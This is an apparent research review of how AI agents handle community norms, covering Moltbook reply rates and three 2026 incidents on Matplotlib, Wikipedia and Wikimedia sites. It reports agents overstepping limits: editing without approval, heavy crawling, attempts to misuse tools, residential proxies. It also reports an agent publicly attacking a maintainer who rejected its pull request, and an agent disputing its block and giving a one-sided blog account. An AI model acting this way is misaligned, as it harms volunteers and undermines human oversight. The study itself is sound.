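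This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it covers only four days after the change. The date of the change is also uncertain. The first archived copy of the new version is from March 5. If the researchers split the data there, the "before" period includes some days on which agents already had the new step. Many accounts may not use the checklist. One of the most active accounts performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which looks like a script that posts in bulk.

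Zerhoudi and colleagues explain authors' absence in two ways. They blame the missing step, but they also list the absence among the behaviours that come from the models, because it persisted through every change of instructions. Many of the authors may instead have become inactive. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped two days before the data ended, and an agent that its owner has switched off can't reply.

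Later data don't resolve this either. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook up to July 31 with six months of Reddit from 2008, just after Reddit users became able to create communities. Moltbook still had fewer two-way exchanges. However, their analysis combines the whole period, and Moltbook's own counter had already passed 12 million comments by March 3. If that count is comparable to theirs, about two thirds of the comments come from the first five weeks, so the combined results could easily hide an improvement in the spring.

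Reddit's age is a less likely explanation, because the five subreddits already had a return rate of 39.6% in their first six months. Those communities had an advantage, though, since many of their first members probably knew Reddit's norms from elsewhere on the site.

### Sanctions without an answer

Other studies also found that Moltbook's conversations are shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that 6.5% of comments received a reply. In *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), the chance of a reply was 9.4% within five minutes and only 9.8% within an hour. These fast replies probably come from agents working through a feed of new material, since an author who returned at the next half-hourly check would usually answer later. However, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments,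 although the chains of replies were short.

Two studies nevertheless found agents objecting to one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts. They identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which an agent might also use when agreeing with a post about security, so the true difference is uncertain.

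*MoltNet* (2026) studied reactions to "protocol" posts, which contain machine-readable code instead of ordinary talk. Agents complained about these posts in 30 of the 60 submolts that discussed them but were not dominated by them. The complaints are evidence that some agents treat such posts as unacceptable, and other readers can learn from them. But the complaints appeared separately from the posts they criticised, so the agents that wrote those posts may never have seen them.

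These findings are compatible with the low return rates, because neither study measured whether the offender replied or changed its behavior. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined agents' later posts and concluded that agents ignore the community's feedback. On this evidence, Moltbook has some sanctions, but there is little sign that agents learn from them.

The forum's other sanctions are also weak. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Silence carries little information, since 59.6% of posts received no comment. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, silence always meant that the newcomer had broken the norm. An agent that interpreted silence the same way on Moltbook would conclude that most posts break a norm.

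### Owners behind the agents

An owner can also decide how often an agent objects. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and varied, among other things, each agent's personality file. An agent with a contrarian personality used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for an agent with the default file. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each personality had only one agent, but a difference this large in the expected direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Some objections on Moltbook may therefore reflect the personality an owner chose more than a norm that the agents share.

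An owner who notices a criticism can also raise the return rate by telling the agent to answer it, and a script that posts without reading can lower it. The comparison with Reddit couldn't separate accounts directed by owners or run by scripts from agents acting on their own, so its 1.2% is a poor estimate of how often a language model would return if its owner had set it up to read its replies.

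## Agents that broke community norms on GitHub and Wikipedia

On Moltbook, authors almost never returned after another member objected. In 2026, two agents sanctioned on sites run by people did return, and both publicly criticised the people who had sanctioned them. One had proposed a change to the charting library Matplotlib, and the other had written articles for Wikipedia. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported a third incident of unapproved edits and heavy traffic, which it attributed to OpenAI's agents.

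These incidents have the advantage of involving real communities, norms and sanctions. But they were not designed as tests and have no control condition, and for some parts of each, the only evidence comes from someone with a stake in the story.

### A task kept for beginners

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request on Matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program that many of Moltbook's agents use. The task was to replace a slow function with faster ones, and it carried the label "good first issue", which projects give to easy tasks for beginners.

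The agent kept a blog about its work. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and Matplotlib's automated tests failed. It then found that the function handles some arrays differently from its replacements, so it reduced the change to nine uses in four files, and the change passed the tests. It planned to look for more "good first issue" tasks to gain experience.

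Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer Matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the task was meant for human contributors. According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions, found that he had made similar changes himself, and published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and insecurity. It then linked to the post in the pull request. The agent's main argument was that Matplotlib had accepted Shambaugh's 25% speed-up but rejected the agent's 36% one.

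Accounts of the timing differ. Mossdorf's *WTF*, a news report from the German site Heise, puts the closure on Wednesday, February 11, and the start of Shambaugh's troubles on the next day. According to the agent's blog, both the closure and the attack happened on February 11, and everything took place within two hours. Shambaugh's series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, supports the agent's date. It reconstructs the account's activity and identifies a continuous block of 59 hours that began on Tuesday evening, with the attack eight hours in. The agent also submitted the pull request during this block, so the attack came at most eight hours later.

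The agent completed the first two steps of normative competence. It noticed the sanction and knew which behaviour had drawn it, since its log quotes Shambaugh's reason. But it didn't adjust its behaviour, and it seems to have missed the norm's purpose. Shambaugh explains that he had spent longer writing up the task than he would have needed to do it himself, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. His own speed-ups are therefore a poor comparison, since he isn't a beginner. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone.)

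A few hours earlier, the agent had responded much better to the failed tests than it did to the closure. This may be partly because it could fix a failed test but couldn't become a human contributor. It could comply with the closure only by dropping the task or asking what else it could do.

### What Matplotlib had written down

Matplotlib had put only part of the norm in writing. In a November 2025 copy of its *Contributing guide*, the project told people who used AI to make sure they understood their changes and could explain them. It also warned that it might reject low-value contributions that seemed to come from an AI. But it described good first issues as "particularly suited for new contributors" without reserving them for people.

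An agent that took this guide literally could have thought it was complying. The agent was a new contributor, and it correctly explained on its blog why its first attempt failed. To find the norm, it had to infer that the guide addresses people who use AI as a tool, and that tasks for newcomers exist to benefit the newcomers. Shambaugh wrote in the pull-request thread that the guide or the comments on the task would have shown the agent why Matplotlib didn't accept AI contributions there, but the November copy only partly supports this.

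The agent's reply, a comment linking to its attack, broke a much clearer rule. The same copy of the guide told contributors not to post a language model's output as comments on GitHub.

Matplotlib's rules on AI have become stricter over time. An earlier version of the guide only advised contributors to be wary of posting AI output as comments. The current version lists agents that interact directly with the project as an unacceptable use of AI and warns that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues. The project made these additions after November 2025, but they may have come before the incident, so they aren't evidence that the incident caused them.

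### The person behind MJ Rathbun

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment. According to the operator's account, as quoted by Shambaugh, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator told it to keep a blog and set its own reminders to check for replies, and otherwise sent it short messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

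The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not", because the surrounding sentences are all denials.

The operator did shape the agent in other ways. OpenClaw agents have a personality file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be "an asshole". The operator doesn't know when the lines about free speech and standing down appeared. The agent could edit the file and had spent some time on Moltbook early on, so it may have added them itself. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with personality files on Moltbook suggests that such lines can have a large effect.

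Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without instructions, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. The 59 hours of activity, at regular intervals day and night, are strong evidence against a person pretending. This activity does little to distinguish between the other two explanations, because an operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any time. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, also thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but pointed out that it is trivial to prompt one to do it.

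Shambaugh therefore bases his preference for the first explanation on weaker evidence, such as the operator's word, the operator's decision to come forward, and the absence of other attacks by the agent. He was the target, but he has no obvious reason to prefer one explanation, and he argues that both are bad news.

The same uncertainty affects the agent's apology. Mossdorf reports that a day after the attack, the agent published a second post in which it admitted to crossing a line and promised to read project guidelines more carefully. The agent may have learned from a sanction. But if its operator had already responded to its reports of criticism by telling it to "act more professional", it may have been obeying the operator rather than the community. It also left the attack online after apologising and kept submitting code to other projects.

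### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has allowed bots for years, as long as their operators disclose them and the community approves them first. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing without this approval. The fullest description of what followed is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, by a blogger who used Claude to help analyse the long discussions.

The agent edited pages on AI safety and forecasting and wrote several new articles. One of them, about a site for long-term bets, was competent enough to pass a casual review. On March 6, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as an AI's. When they raised this, the agent replied that it ran on Claude and OpenClaw. It also added a notice to its user page saying that it was an AI and took responsibility for its sources.

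One editor then posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding, and the agent stopped. Another editor blocked the account. According to the news site ForkLog, the reason was Wikipedia's rule against unregistered bots. Wikipedia also had a rule against using AI to write new articles from scratch.

The agent probably fell silent because the string had stopped the model, not because it accepted the block. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked what its purpose was, and the agent answered at length on its talk page, which it could still edit. Somebody posted the string again, this time without effect. According to The Wikipedian, the editor who investigated found that the operator had changed the agent's code in the meantime, so the agent's return was partly a human decision.

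The agent then complained on its talk page. It cited Wikipedia's civility policy against an editor who had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It also described the stop string as harassment and argued that questions about its operator's identity were an attack on a private person. The block kept it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. Editors responded by taking away its access to the talk page.

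The complaint shows that the agent knew Wikipedia's policies, but this knowledge is mostly recall, since the policies are public and probably common in training data. The agent applied them less well. It objected to questions about its operator, although it had already given the operator's full name unprompted, which may itself have broken a Wikipedia rule against revealing people's identities. It also seems not to have foreseen how volunteers would react to a conduct complaint from a bot they had just blocked.

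Afterwards the agent wrote about the episode on its own blog and on Moltbook. On the blog it called the block "fair" but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and it left out the complaint. ForkLog quotes it as saying that it had chosen its own topics and used verifiable sources.

IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) names the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. Jacobs confirmed this and said he might have suggested that the agent write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. The blog posts are therefore poor evidence that the agent would have protested publicly on its own. The talk page complaint is somewhat better evidence, because nobody has reported that Jacobs suggested it.

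### Edits and traffic attributed to OpenAI

The third incident involved many agents and no conversation. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published the results of an investigation into whether "rogue" agents had used its sites. The investigation focused on agents operated by OpenAI, after reports that such agents had used other public wikis to coordinate with each other.

The foundation identified edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, which are wiki areas for practising, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. The agents broke the rules because nobody had disclosed them or asked for approval, though a person making the same test edits would probably have broken none. The foundation also reports unsuccessful attempts to misuse some of its tools to fetch data from other sites.

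The traffic was a bigger practical problem. The agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. The foundation thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. It found no evidence that the agents had coordinated on its systems or compromised any data.

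The foundation says it believes the agents were linked to OpenAI but doesn't explain how it identified them. It also doesn't publish the number of edits or any record of the agents' reasoning. The statement is good evidence that bots edited without approval, but it contains almost nothing about the information those bots had.

### Not knowing a norm, disputing it and ignoring it

| | MJ Rathbun | TomWikiAssist | Agents attributed to OpenAI |
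|---|---|---|---|
| Was the norm written? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Could the agent have seen it? | Some of it, in the public guide | Yes, on public pages | Probably, on the same public pages |
| Did it show that it understood? | Yes, after the closure, but it rejected the norm | Partly: it called the block fair | No evidence |
| What did it do after the sanction? | Attacked the maintainer, then apologised | Filed a complaint and blogged | No sanction reported |
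| How far did a human steer it? | Personality file and brief messages; role in the attack uncertain | Operator changed its code and may have suggested the blogging | Unknown |

An agent may break a norm because it doesn't know the norm, disputes it, or puts another goal first. The first breach often looks the same in all three cases, but the difference usually appears when somebody tells the agent about the norm. An agent that didn't know should stop, one that disputes the norm will argue, and one that puts its goal first will carry on or try to hide.

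By this standard, MJ Rathbun probably didn't know the norm at first. It openly planned to take on more tasks for beginners, and its later promise to read guidelines more carefully suggests that it hadn't read Matplotlib's closely. After the closure, it knew the norm and disputed it. It apologized for attacking Shambaugh, which isn't the same as accepting that some tasks are only for people.

TomWikiAssist is harder to classify because nothing shows whether it had read the rules on bots before March 6. It disclosed what it was as soon as editors asked, which makes deliberate concealment less likely, although it could have put the notice on its user page from the start. Afterwards it mainly disputed how editors enforced the norm.

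In the third incident, the agents tried to use other people's tools to get data. They may have ignored a norm to reach their goal, or they may never have considered whether they needed approval. The test above can't distinguish these explanations, because the foundation doesn't report that anyone objected while the agents were active. For the same reason, we can't tell from the incident whether they would have learned from a sanction.

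Another account, a suspected agent called HermeneuticMind, is a better example of ignoring warnings. According to The Wikipedian, Wikipedia's administrators discussed the account on March 19. It was making AI-written edits across a range of articles, had ignored warnings, and used residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from private homes. But the operator may have set up the proxies, and the agent may never have read the warnings, like the Moltbook agents that had no step for checking replies.

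These distinctions matter because telling an agent about a norm helps only if the agent didn't already know it. In Dang and colleagues' tests, agents followed fewer than a third of the rules about AI-assisted contributions even when they had those rules in a file. A clearer guide might have kept MJ Rathbun from taking the task, but an agent with the same personality file could have read the rule and attacked the maintainers over it anyway.

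Members of any community argue about its rules, so disputing a norm doesn't by itself show a lack of competence. But communities also have norms about how to argue. Shambaugh told the agent in the pull-request thread that a contributor who disagrees with a decision should first ask for an explanation, and that a public attack would be inappropriate whether or not a policy mentioned it. This norm about how to argue is widely shared, and almost any current model could state it. MJ Rathbun's attack therefore resembles the failures in NormAct, where agents knew a familiar norm but didn't apply it while pursuing a goal. Unlike MJ Rathbun, the agents in NormAct had no personality file that encouraged them to push back.

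In all three incidents, the community objected to who was contributing or how, so better work would not have resolved the objection. For example, a faster function written by an agent still doesn't teach a beginner anything, and an article can be well sourced and still come from an unapproved bot. An agent could comply only by asking first or by not contributing.

### How the communities responded

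Shambaugh wrote that personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the situation developed. He was patient with the agent because norms between people and agents are still new, and he held whoever had deployed it responsible for its conduct. He also asked agents not to lobby the maintainers about their AI policy. Later he asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The account then became inactive.

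Matplotlib's guide now lets maintainers ban people who harm the project by using AI irresponsibly, or report them to GitHub. Its pull request form asks contributors whether they used AI. Other projects have similar rules. The Carpentries, which teaches programming to researchers, forbids agents that automate contributions, and its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* also rejects AI-generated solutions to good first issues. An agent that had learned the norm from one of these two projects could have guessed it in the other.

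Wikipedia's editors were already discussing protection against agents when TomWikiAssist appeared. Their thread had begun in mid-February and eventually drew over 140 comments. Some editors thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" was enough. Others replied that it was written for bots that edit very fast, while an agent can edit at a human pace.

On March 20, according to Particle.news, the English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule on AI-written text. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook After Getting Banned* quotes the rule as prohibiting the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content". The two exceptions are that editors may use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, as long as they include no text that the model generated, and to help with translations.

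Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* gives the vote as 40 to 2. This figure may be unreliable, because the same article wrongly claims that the agent edited for weeks before anyone noticed. The account was less than a week old when editors flagged it. Editors also blocked the agent before the new rule existed, although some headlines describe the block as enforcement of that rule.

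The new rule is easier to apply than a judgement about quality, because an editor doesn't have to show that an AI-written article is wrong. But editors still have to detect that an AI wrote it. TomWikiAssist admitted it was an AI agent when asked. If an agent denied it, editors would have to judge from style alone.

Most of the activity the Wikimedia Foundation reported was traffic, not edits, so a rule for editors can't solve its problem. The Foundation criticised AI companies for leaving volunteers and small organisations to deal with the consequences. It demands that agents at least identify themselves, so that a site can choose how agents may use it. Identification would help with the second and third incidents, but it would have changed little at Matplotlib, where the maintainers already knew the contributor was an agent.

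### Why incidents give no rate

These stories don't show whether agents break norms often or rarely, because nobody knows how many agents were taking part or how many of the others behaved well.

We can't estimate how often agents break community norms from news stories alone, because we would also need to know how many agents contribute and what share of breaches people report. Suppose 1,000 agents contribute to communities like GitHub and Wikipedia in a year, and three make the news for breaking a norm. If people report every breach, 0.3% of the agents broke a norm. If people report only one breach in a hundred, about 300 agents did, or 30%. With 100,000 agents, both percentages would be a hundred times smaller.

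The known cases also probably overrepresent agents that are open about being agents, because those that hide it are harder to catch. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, and TomWikiAssist disclosed what it was when editors asked. One Wikipedia editor was willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that edited undetected.

Dramatic cases also get more news coverage. Maintainers close roughly a quarter of agents' pull requests, and an agent that accepts the decision doesn't make the news. The Wikipedian thought that TomWikiAssist had caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. HermeneuticMind shut down without complaining or publishing a blog post, and it is much less well known, even though it had ignored warnings and TomWikiAssist had answered the ones it received.

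Counting the agents that go unnoticed would not be enough either, because a researcher would have to decide for each community whether going unnoticed counts as success. An unapproved agent that edits Wikipedia unnoticed for a year has been breaking the rule on bots the whole time, however good its edits are. On a project that welcomes AI contributions, an agent that draws no attention may be following every norm.

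To estimate what share of agents break norms, researchers would need to list the agents before anyone knows how they will behave. They could, for example, deploy their own agents with a community's consent and follow all of them, much as Wilson and colleagues did with 13 agents on Moltbook. They could then divide the number of agents that broke a norm by the total.

A smaller study of MJ Rathbun is already possible because Shambaugh has published data on the account's GitHub activity. Somebody could find every pull request that maintainers closed and check how the agent replied to each. This would show whether the attack on Shambaugh was typical of how the agent responded to rejection, though only for one agent with an unusually combative personality file.
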